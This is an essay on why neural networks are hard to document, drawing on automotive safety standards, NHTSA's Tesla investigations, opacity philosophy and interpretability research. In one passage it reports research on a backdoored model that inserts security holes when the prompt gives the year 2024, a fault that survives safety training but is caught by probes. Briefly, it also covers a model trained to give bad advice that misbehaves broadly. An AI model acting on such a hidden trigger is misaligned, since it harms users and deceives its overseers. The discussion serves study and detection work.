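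ISO 26262 is mainly about faults, such as a broken sensor or a mistake in a program. But a camera system can be dangerous even without a fault, for instance if it fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. ISO 21448, issued in 2022, covers such cases and foreseeable misuse. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers must make the known hazardous situations rare or harmless and search for unknown ones. Since they can't list every unknown hazard, they have to argue from simulation and road tests that little danger remains, which can take an enormous number of test miles.

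ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the whole car. They also write requirements for the training and test data and check the data against them. They must argue in an assurance case that the component's remaining errors are tolerable, and they must monitor the component after the car goes on sale. Kroll recommends roughly the same approach, which depends on engineers being able to specify what good training data is.

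### Ten interviews about training data

In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) found that many engineers had difficulty with this. They interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each, with two researchers in every interview. Eight of the interviewees worked in industry, in fields such as car making, automated driving and telecommunications, and two were academics with industrial experience. The team sorted the answers into themes and checked the themes with a group of 13 researchers, three of whom had also been interviewees. They identified 17 problems in six groups.

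Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One of them, Interviewee F, who develops and tests automated driving, asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another said that requiring images to contain a road does not specify what properties the road should have. Five found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. An engineer complained that ISO 26262 sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but only prescribes a process for software. ISO/PAS 8800, which appeared after the interviews, calls for developers to write data requirements, but the amount of data needed from dark conditions still depends on the product.

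The interviewees had similar trouble with runtime monitors, separate programs that watch a model in use and can raise an alarm or override it. A network often reports a confidence score with each answer, but the engineers could not say how high the score had to be for an answer to be safe to accept. A monitor also uses scarce computing power, and it may reject some of the model's correct detections. One developer objected that companies were moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both.

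Interviewee F gave two explanations of why the network was a black box. F first said that nobody could say anything about its inner behaviour, and later blamed a supplier that would not share the details: "That's not our choice. That's because we have a supplier". F was describing both inference-opacity and opacity by secrecy. Heyn and colleagues treat the protection of trade secrets as a root cause, arguing that it keeps engineers from seeing the model's internal states and working out how it might fail. They recommend against restrictive protection.

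But chip makers keep secrets too, and their customers still build safe brakes, because the chip comes with a safety manual that lists its possible failures and the assumptions behind its use. If F's supplier could write something similar about its network, F would have much less need to see inside. If the supplier doesn't know how the network fails either, F would still have to work that out after disclosure. Ten interviews can't show which situation is more common, especially since the companies helped choose the interviewees.

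### Can warnings make up for what the manual leaves out?

When carmakers cannot list every condition in which a feature fails, they rely on the driver to catch the unlisted failures. The largest body of evidence on how well this works concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or there was too little evidence. In 211 of the others, a Tesla drove into a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

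For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 cases with records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had met the car's requirements for showing they were paying attention.

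In a recall report filed with NHTSA in December 2023, Tesla said that Autosteer without the city-streets feature was meant for controlled-access highways, and that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. It also conceded that the car's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars and sent them a software update. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the changes included larger alerts and a week's suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had received the update by the end of 2025.

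It is less clear that the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes a new inquiry that the agency opened in April 2024 after identifying 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily switch it off. PropertyCasualty360 reported that the agency's testers found no difference in when the driver warnings began.

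NHTSA's explanation is that drivers expected more from the system than it could do. The name "Autopilot" suggested that the car was in charge, while other companies used more modest words such as "assist". Autosteer also switched off when a driver tried to correct the steering by hand, which discouraged drivers from taking part. Another, simpler reason is probably that a driver who has covered thousands of miles without trouble has strong evidence that the warning doesn't apply today. The tyre lamp, by contrast, comes on only when a tyre needs air.

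A manual could counter this impression with a figure for how often the feature fails, but Tesla didn't have a reliable one. NHTSA found that the company mostly received data about crashes in which airbags or similar devices had deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

Later inquiries concern Full Self-Driving, a Tesla feature that also handles city streets under the driver's supervision. In October 2025 the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that NHTSA was investigating 2.88 million cars with the feature over traffic violations, including running red lights. NHTSA had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In March 2026 it moved a separate inquiry into the feature to a stage that typically comes before a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). That inquiry covers about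 3.2 million cars, and Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* lists its main concerns as poor visibility and whether the system's warnings work.

Some inquiries have ended in Tesla's favour. NHTSA closed one into unexpected braking, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" (*PE22002 Close Resume*). In April 2026 it closed another into Smart Summon, which lets owners use a phone to call their car across a car park, because the crashes were rare and minor. But the Smart Summon crashes show how a car can leave its operating conditions without the user being warned. According to Electrek, snow had blocked the cameras in at least two of them, and the system did not detect this before the cars hit parked vehicles. Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation, so any account of the feature's limits would have had to be revised repeatedly.

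Robotaxis have no driver to warn. Their tyre placard needs only a small change. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 110* (2026) proposes that vehicles without manual controls could carry it on the left, since they have no driver's side. Warnings to stay attentive can't be adapted this way, so makers have to build that caution into the software. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency is considering a petition about a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA has also opened an inquiry into 2,895 robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, over violations around school buses. Waymo completed a software fix in November 2025, but CBT News reports that most of the incidents happened after that, according to NHTSA.

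## Which parts of a trained network resist being written down?

Engineers can write a short manual for a tyre because they know what makes tyres fail. They have no comparable theory of how a large neural network turns a camera image into a decision to brake. Søgaard asks which properties of these networks are responsible. His answer matters for manuals because makers can address only some of these properties by keeping better records.

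He distinguishes two things that experts may be unable to explain after inspecting a network. The network is inference-opaque if they can't say why, in general, it gives the output y for the input x. It is training-opaque if they can't say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data. Similarly, a doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Experts can sometimes explain one output but not the next, and the words "in general" mean that such a network is still inference-opaque.

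### Five suspected causes

Critics have blamed five properties of neural networks for their opacity. Søgaard tests a property by adding it to a model that people already find easy to follow and asking whether they could still follow it. Removing the property from a neural network would not be a good test, because the other properties might keep the network opaque. His starting models include a small decision tree, which is a series of if-then questions, and Naive Bayes, a statistical method that can, for instance, judge a film review by how often each of its words occurred in favourable and unfavourable reviews.

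| Property | Meaning | Søgaard's reasoning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has very many parameters | Nobody can follow a tree with a million branches | Yes | No |
| Continuity | It calculates with smoothly varying numbers | So does a small Naive Bayes model, which people can follow | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output does not change in proportion to its input | The same is true of income tax with thresholds | No | No |
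| Instrumentality | Nobody assigned a meaning to its inner quantities | A tree stays readable if it uses a combined quantity, such as volume times density | No | No |
| Incrementality | It learns from small batches of data, one after another | Even a network with two parameters can depend on the order of the batches | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

Size alone can make a model's decision hard to follow. When a Naive Bayes model calls a short review favourable because four positive words outweigh two negative ones, a reader can check the result. But no reader can keep the balance in mind if the review runs to thousands of words and most of them count, even though the method is the same. The model is still not training-opaque, because each parameter is a frequency that anyone can recount from the data.

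Incrementality is easiest to see in a model with one weight. Let f(x) = wx again, with w starting at 2 and a learning rate of 0.25. Example A pairs the input 1 with the output 4, and example B pairs the input 1 with the output 0. Each training step moves w halfway towards the example's output. If A comes first, w goes from 2 to 3 and then to 1.5. If B comes first, w goes from 2 to 1 and then to 2.5. The data are the same in both cases, but someone who has only the data and the finished weight can't reconstruct how one led to the other. A method that averaged the two outputs would give 2 in either order.

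Søgaard's test depends on his judgement of what people would find easy, and he did not try it on readers. He also concedes that he can't prove size is the only cause of inference-opacity. He can say only that he has found no small model with it.

However, engineers have documented very large systems, such as modern processors, which contain tens of billions of transistors and still come with usable datasheets. A processor's designers group transistors into logic gates, gates into adders and memory cells, and those into larger units, and describe each unit by what it does. An engineer working at one level can ignore the levels below. Søgaard's enormous decision tree has no such levels, so it is too large for a reader to understand. Beisbart (2026) names the lack of informative higher-level descriptions as one reason researchers struggle with machine learning models. On this view, a large network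 is hard to understand because it has billions of parameters and nobody knows which of them belong together. Developers only have to design the training process, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, so they never draw up a parts list they could publish.

### What did the network learn?

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* discusses Søgaard's distinction alongside an earlier one by the philosopher Florian Boge, who separates how a network learns from what it learns. "How-opacity" is close to training-opacity. "What-opacity" means not knowing which patterns in the data the network has learned to rely on, so it concerns the world the data describe as well as the network.

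Boge takes his examples from particle physics. In one study, physicists used simulated collisions to train a network to recognise the traces of a new particle. The network did almost as well with only basic measurements, such as the momentum of each track, as it did when they added quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that has decayed. It had apparently learned something equivalent to those quantities by itself. In another study, researchers found out what the network was using without examining its internals. They adjusted the data so that the mass no longer carried any information. The network could then no longer distinguish the traces of one hypothetical particle from background. It could still distinguish those of another until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the particles flew apart.

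Boge considers what-opacity unique to deep learning and argues that a scientist could reduce it without reducing how-opacity, or the other way round. Søgaard sees nothing unique about neural networks, since other learning methods also produce models too large to follow. The dispute affects what a manual should contain. In the pneumonia case, the hospital needed to know what the model had learned about asthma, but did not need an account of the arithmetic. The physicists' method would help find such facts, but it works only for quantities that someone thinks of removing.

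Philosophers have not agreed on how many problems "opacity" should cover. *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) discusses the term, and Beisbart sees two ways to settle its use. It could cover the various difficulties that people have with machine learning, or it could be reserved for one specific problem that explains many of them. The first use is too broad for anyone writing a manual, because a document that solves one of these difficulties may not help with another.

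### Short descriptions and faithful ones

To reduce inference-opacity, Søgaard suggests replacing the network with a smaller description that behaves in nearly the same way. He compares this to summarising a text. A half-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave out more than a full page does, and researchers who build summarising programs find that more general summaries also contain more statements that the original does not support. A description of a network should be short and it should be faithful, and each goal gets in the way of the other. Søgaard treats the choice as a problem of minimising a weighted sum:

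error + λ × length

The error measures how far the description departs from the network, and λ is the penalty for each additional line. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank wants to describe the network that approves its loans. The error is then the percentage of applications on which the description and the network disagree.

| Description | Rules | Error | Sum if λ = 0.1 | Sum if λ = 0.01 |
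|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about income | 1 | 12 | 12.1 | 12.01 |
| Rules about income and debts | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.05 |
| A full rulebook | 200 | 2 | 22 | 4 |

A customer with ten minutes to spare should get the five rules, and an auditor with a month should get the rulebook, much as a car comes with an owner's manual and a mechanic uses a service manual. But neither document describes the network exactly, and the percentages don't show where the errors are. If the 6% of cases where the rules and the network disagree are scattered among borderline applicants, the five rules may do little harm. If those cases all involve self-employed applicants, the rules are a poor guide to how the network treats that group.

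The trade-off is severe for large networks. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a billion parameters would still have 50 million. At the other extreme, heat maps that mark the important parts of an image are easy to read, but research suggests that existing methods for producing them are unreliable.

Demichelis (2024) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that the hope of complete transparency is vain, because an explanation of a network has to contain less information than the network. A map likewise helps a traveller because it leaves things out. Demichelis illustrates this with a story by Jorge Luis Borges, in which the mapmakers of an empire draw a map as large as the empire and later generations find it useless.

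That conclusion is right about descriptions of how a network works, but a manual also contains other kinds of statement. The tyre placard is short and true because it gives a limit within which the tyre is safe and doesn't describe what happens in the rubber. "The makers did not test this model on scans of children" is also short and true. So the makers of a network can avoid part of Søgaard's trade-off by claiming less, but not if they want to tell a mechanic which part caused a fault.

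How short a faithful description of a network could be depends on what is inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect explanation with compression. A table of a pendulum's positions might fill a book, but an equation and a starting position can reproduce it because the motion follows a rule. A list of random numbers can't be shortened because it follows no rule. A network that handles new cases well must have picked up some regularities in its data, which gives researchers a reason to look for rules inside it. People may not be able to understand those rules, since compression is not sufficient for understanding, and a zip file is no easier to read than the document it was made from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that people could understand them the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and present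 it as a conjecture on which the whole field of mechanistic interpretability depends.

### How researchers look for the parts

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal components. Its researchers have an advantage over biologists, because they can read every number inside a network exactly, change any of them and run the same input again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets two conditions for calling work mechanistic. The work must deal with what is inside the model, and it must show cause and effect by intervening there, not just correlation.

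The obvious parts to study are the neurons, but most of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more things than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features, which are properties of the input that the network uses, such as "mentions a city". The network can assign each feature a direction in the plane:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
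- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the matching numbers in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature 1 is present, its reading is 1 and the other two total −0.5 each, which becomes zero. If features 1 and 2 are present together, each reads only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as features seldom occur together, which is true of most things that people write about. But the first neuron has no single meaning, because all three features affect it.

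To recover the features, researchers often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of neuron values in a layer, converts it into a much longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero, and tries to rebuild the original list from that. Its loss function typically looks like this:

(difference between the original and rebuilt values)² + λ × (sum of the entries in the long list)

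The first term rewards faithfulness and the second rewards brevity, so engineers have built Søgaard's trade-off into the tool. Each entry in the long list is a candidate feature. Researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, label it, and test the label by turning the feature up or down. In 2024 Anthropic found that a feature in one of its Claude models responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up far enough, the model brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

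The measured loss of faithfulness is considerable. In the same year, OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. When researchers replaced GPT-4's internal values with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The parts list can also change from one attempt to the next. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported training sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same layer of a language model, changing only the random starting values. In one case, only about 30% of the features matched. The features may still be useful, but it is hard to argue that either list is simply what the network contains.

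Several labels can fit the same examples. Demichelis recalls the philosopher W. V. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Demichelis applies this to the image model that identified wolves by the snow around them, but the problem is the same for researchers who label a feature after reading twenty texts that activate it. They can rule out some of the wrong labels by turning the feature up and down.

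### One sentence about Dallas

Once they have features, researchers look for circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another to produce a behaviour. Anthropic's researchers published some of the best-known examples in March 2025, using the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, they gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". The model could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. The researchers found out as follows:

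1. They trained a replacement for part of the model, in which about 30 million features did the work of the neurons.
2. They ran the sentence and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Wherever the replacement's values differed from the real model's, they added a correction, so that the totals came out right for this sentence.
3. They discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributed.
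4. They went back to the real model to test the diagram. They suppressed the Texas features and put in features for California, taken from another sentence. The model now answered "Sacramento".

The fourth step provides evidence for this explanation. If the model had only memorised the answer for Dallas, swapping the state should not have produced California's capital.

The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the diagrams showed only part of the computation, and a person needed several hours to understand one for a prompt of a few dozen words. On a smaller research model, the best replacement, without corrections, predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Nobody has a good way of measuring how much of a model's behaviour the method explains, and the success rate on a selection of short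 prompts can't be assumed to hold for the rest.

Another of their examples shows why users can't get a service manual by asking the model for one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, another determined that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the school method is behaviourally faithful because it gives the same answers as the model, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires each step of the explanation to match what happens at that stage inside the model. A user who only wants the answer doesn't need the real steps, but an engineer trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong does, because the two methods fail on different sums.

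Researchers can build networks that are easier to read. In its 2025 work on sparse circuits, OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers then isolated the circuit that one model used to close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that information to the place where the quotation ends. The circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they removed the circuit's few connections. This description is very close to an entry in a service manual. But such models are small and need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and the circuit does not explain the kinds of behavior that worry people about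 AI.

### What developers do with the findings

Developers have used partial knowledge of a network to diagnose and repair faults, as they might with a service manual. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied why a model they had trained to give wrong advice in one narrow field began to behave badly in others. They found a feature that was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity in a normal model caused the bad behaviour, and reducing it in the altered model made the behaviour less common. A little further training on good examples largely corrected the problem.

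The most practical tool is the probe, which is simpler than any circuit. It is a small classifier that reads a model's internal values and estimates whether some condition is present, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that such probes were helping to catch misuse in public versions of its Gemini models. Like a dashboard warning lamp, a probe can alert an operator that something is probably wrong without explaining why.

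Barez and colleagues describe a case that shows how far such a lamp can help. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Follow-up work showed that a simple probe could detect when the behaviour had been triggered, though the probe did not remove it either. The probe scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen triggered case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The researchers could calculate that score because they had planted the fault and knew which cases were which. A model's makers have no such labels for a fault that nobody planted.

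Experts disagree about whether to expect much more. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, because the field started from a mistaken assumption. It notes that Google DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. Ordinary probes had detected harmful requests better than the autoencoders' features had. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The OpenAI and Dallas results make "failed" too strong a word, but the DeepMind finding weakens the hope that a list of features will be more useful than a simple probe.

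Barez and colleagues, who take neither side, cover methods up to the middle of 2026 and find that the safety benefit of mechanistic understanding is "largely untested", although many researchers take it for granted. They complain that researchers often accept an explanation because it seems intuitively right. In their view, the field most urgently needs better ways to check explanations, along with safety benchmarks. They also warn that changing a behaviour by intervening in a network is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism that produces it. By that standard, engineers know from the Golden Gate feature where to intervene, but not what normally determines the topics the model talks about.

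Mechanistic interpretability therefore can't yet provide a service manual for a large model, though it can provide some ways to detect problems, a few repairs and detailed diagrams of a small number of behaviours. Most of this work also requires access to a model's internal values, which customers of commercial systems usually lack. This secrecy makes a complex model even harder to document, because outside engineers can't look for the parts that its makers haven't found.

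### What good records would remove

A complete account of training looks impossibly large at first. If training changes each of a billion parameters once per batch, and there are a million batches, it makes 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁵ changes. Reading one change per second would take about 32 million years. Søgaard counts at least m × n² interactions for n parameters and m batches, which would be 10²⁴ here. That is the right order of magnitude if the account has to cover how every parameter affected every other one at each step, but a list of the changes alone needs only m × n entries.

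But makers can recover any change without having stored it. If they keep the starting values, the code, the data and the order in which the algorithm used the data, they can replay the training. They also have to control how their chips round numbers, because parallel calculations can otherwise give slightly different results each time. Søgaard observes that makers often don't keep the order of the data. This part of training-opacity is a documentation failure of the kind Kroll complains about, and better records would remove it.

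A replay shows how a weight reached its value, but it doesn't give a reason that could go in a manual. To find out what one document contributed to a model, engineers would have to leave it out and train again, which means a full training run for each document they want to check. Some methods need less computation to estimate which examples influenced an output, but Søgaard considers them generally unreliable. If two networks start from different random values, different examples will influence them, even when they learn from the same data in the same order.

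Stein and Raidl trace the difficulty to three features that training shares with other complex processes, such as the weather. Small differences at the start can grow, each change to the network feeds back into the next, and the effect of anything depends on its context. The model with a single weight shows the last two. Example A raised w by 1 when it came first and by 1.5 when it came after B. So A's contribution has no fixed value, even with only two examples and a complete record of training.

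Records are more useful for larger questions, such as where a model's habit came from. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward without explaining any individual weight, because it had kept the scores that the reward gave to different answers. Makers can also record which datasets they added between two versions and what each stage of training was meant to achieve, and this will often be enough to find the source of a new habit.

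Søgaard argues that inference-opacity is different because no training record could remove it. Training starts from random values, which could, by an extraordinary coincidence, exactly match those of a finished network. This network would have no training history, but it would be just as hard to understand as the trained one. In both cases, experts lack a readable account of the calculation, and only research on the network itself can provide it. Researchers can still use training records to decide where to look.

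Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, therefore argue that the best way to make a system transparent depends on the case. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle in some core respects, so that perhaps no user or developer can understand them. The evidence doesn't establish this, since researchers were able to read the circuit for quotation marks and nobody has proved that larger circuits must stay unreadable. For models sold today, though, the practical result is the same. Even if a maker gave a hospital every record it has, the hospital's engineers would still have to run the network on an unfamiliar kind of scan to find out what it does.

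## Is it reasonable to rely on a device whose workings nobody understands?

That hospital still has to decide whether to use the network. If nobody can explain how it reads a scan, a doctor who acts on its answer may seem to be guessing. Philosophers debated a similar problem with computer simulations before neural networks became common.

Paul Humphreys defined opacity with simulations in mind. He also defined a stronger condition, essential epistemic opacity, in which a person's nature makes it impossible for her to know everything that bears on whether to believe a result. A climate simulation involves more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so it is essentially opaque to all humans.

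Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat the steps of a computation as steps in an argument for its result, like the lines of a proof. To survey the argument, a person needs access to every step and enough time to check them all, though she may group steps she already understands. A programmer who knows how a processor adds two numbers can count each addition as one step, so a short program that displays "hello world" need not be opaque to her.

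If people had to survey every step of a computation before believing its result, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek quote, avoids this conclusion much as Kroll does. He considers opacity a symptom of poor software engineering and says that well-structured programs are not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one module from people working on another. They instead drop the requirement that anyone survey the steps.

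### Computational reliabilism

In the 1970s the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about the retina. Computational reliabilism applies this to computers, so a belief based on the output of a reliable computational process is justified. In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma used the theory to defend opaque AI in medicine.

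The person also needs reasons to think that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept four kinds:

- **Verification and validation.** Engineers verify that the program performs the intended calculation, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** They change the assumptions or settings and see whether the result survives.
- **A history of use.** They look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed.
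- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the method suits the problem.

None of these reasons requires anyone to follow the computation itself. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) presents a later version of the theory, which groups the reasons differently, under technical performance, the science built into the system, and scrutiny by other people. Durán uses this grouping to reject a network whose developers claimed it could recognise criminals from their faces with about 95% accuracy. The network had no basis in any theory of why people commit crimes, and no scientific debate had followed the findings. So a reliabilist can consistently refuse to rely on a model even if it is accurate.

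Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the theory wrongly locates reliability in the computer, when it is a person who forms a belief from the output. Suppose a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the robot's weaknesses will look again. The same output then leads to an unreliable belief in the novice and a reliable one in the developer. Their real example is a German project to build a robot that maps radiation for the emergency services. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

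A doctor and a network that work together also have a joint record. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose counting this record as evidence when the two together have done better than either alone. For example, a doctor might misread 12% of scans and a network 10%, but the two together only 7%. A pair that misreads 45% when its members misread 50% and 55% also passes this test, so a manual should give the error rates as well as the improvement.

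### Aspirin, pacemakers and the wish for an explanation

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that they prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder, and researchers are still unsure why. London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, it can matter more to verify that something works than to explain how.

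Trusting a convincing explanation can even do harm. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such beats often come before sudden death. A large trial then found that patients taking two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

London's comparison supports relying on a network only if someone has tested it about as strictly as a drug. The heart trial counted deaths. If its organisers had counted irregular heartbeats instead, the drugs would have seemed to work. Testing how well a network labels stored scans is closer to counting irregular heartbeats, because it doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors use the network.

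Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a similar case from medical devices. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first but gradually stop. He argues that people can trust a model without being able to interpret it, as long as they can run it on any input they choose. He asks users to state a "contract" that specifies the inputs, the task and what counts as success. They then estimate

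P(the model fulfils the contract | the evidence about its behaviour)

A hospital's contract might require the network to miss no more than 2% of the tumours on scans from the hospital's own machines. If the hospital has plenty of its own scans with known diagnoses, it can measure the miss rate directly. Otherwise it has to infer the rate from tests on other scans, and being able to run the model doesn't show how well those results apply to its own. Shen recognises this difficulty and concedes that an interpretable model may need less data to earn the same trust. His examples are also weaker than they look, since the engineers who design pacemakers know how they work.

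Maya Krishnan questioned in 2020 whether there is a single black box problem. She argued that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and that people usually want it as a means to some other end. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists three such ends from her work: justifying the acceptance of an output, detecting discrimination, and resolving disagreements between a doctor and the system. Reliability figures help justify accepting an output, and separate error rates for different groups can reveal discrimination without anyone examining the model's inner workings.

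Disagreements are harder. Suppose the network classifies a shadow on a scan as a tumour, but the doctor thinks it is a scar from an operation. She can't tell from the network's average accuracy whether it has taken the operation into account. An approximate explanation, such as a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output, may help. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with a network were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had such maps. But they also cite research in which people reported about as much trust after explanations with no real content as after genuine ones.

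Reliability is also not enough for the people whom a decision affects. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes between justifying a model's use for a population and letting one person contest a decision. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) gives the example of someone whose credit card application is rejected. She asks why because she wants reasons that would justify the decision. Even if the bank truthfully answers that its model is right 99% of the time, she still won't know whether it was right about her.

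### Duede's argument

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He considers justifications based on a track record, the reliability of instruments and the reliability of experts, but denies that any familiar kind of justification explains why this reliance can be justified.

He thinks a track record is not enough, because several networks can do equally well on a test and then behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are also so varied that even a large test misses most of them. Because scientists can't read the networks, they can't tell from the score alone which ones have learned something fragile and should be discarded.

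Scientists trust some instruments because a physical process produces their readings. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas atom. An electric field drives this electron into other atoms, which release more electrons, until the pulse is large enough to measure. People can rely on such a process without understanding it. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how lenses magnify, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Once people have found the conditions in which an instrument works, the same physical process will occur whenever those conditions hold. A neural network runs on a physical computer, but Duede argues that its answers depend on the function it has learned, and no law of nature ties that function to tumours.

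Other instruments depend on theory. People can rely on a computer simulation of a double pendulum, for instance, because mathematicians know why its method of approximation works and when it breaks down. Nobody can say what principles a neural network applies or where they stop being valid, even though anyone can write out its function.

When people rely on an expert, they rely on reasons that someone else can examine. A physicist may accept a theorem without checking the proof because a respected mathematician proved it and other mathematicians reviewed the proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who says that a chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". Even if there are reasons for a network's outputs, nobody can inspect them, so a chain that leads to a network does not end with such a person.

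A car seems to fit this argument well. Like the physicist, the driver relies on what others know. She trusts the tyre placard, and so trusts engineers who know that heat destroys tyres and have tested how much heat a tyre can take. Her ignorance does no harm because the engineers' ignorance is limited. But if she switches on a lane-keeping system, she also relies on developers who know how often the network found the lane in tests but can't say why it should find it on a new road.

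But aspirin is a problem for Duede's argument. For decades, the experts whom others ultimately relied on knew only that it worked. Their evidence was what happened to patients, and Hardwig's principle doesn't require evidence about the mechanism. The telescope is a problem too. If people may rely on lenses they don't understand because lenses behave consistently, the same should apply to a network with fixed weights, which gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.

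A better explanation of the difference is how well tests predict results in untested cases. A mercury thermometer that is right at 10°C and 30°C is almost certainly right at 20°C, because mercury expands smoothly. Doctors could expect aspirin to work on new patients because human bodies are similar in the relevant ways. A network that is right about two scans may be wrong about a third that a doctor would place between them. So the argument depends on having some reason to expect the next case to go like the previous ones, though that reason doesn't have to involve physical causes or a theory of the mechanism. With deep learning, such a reason is often missing.

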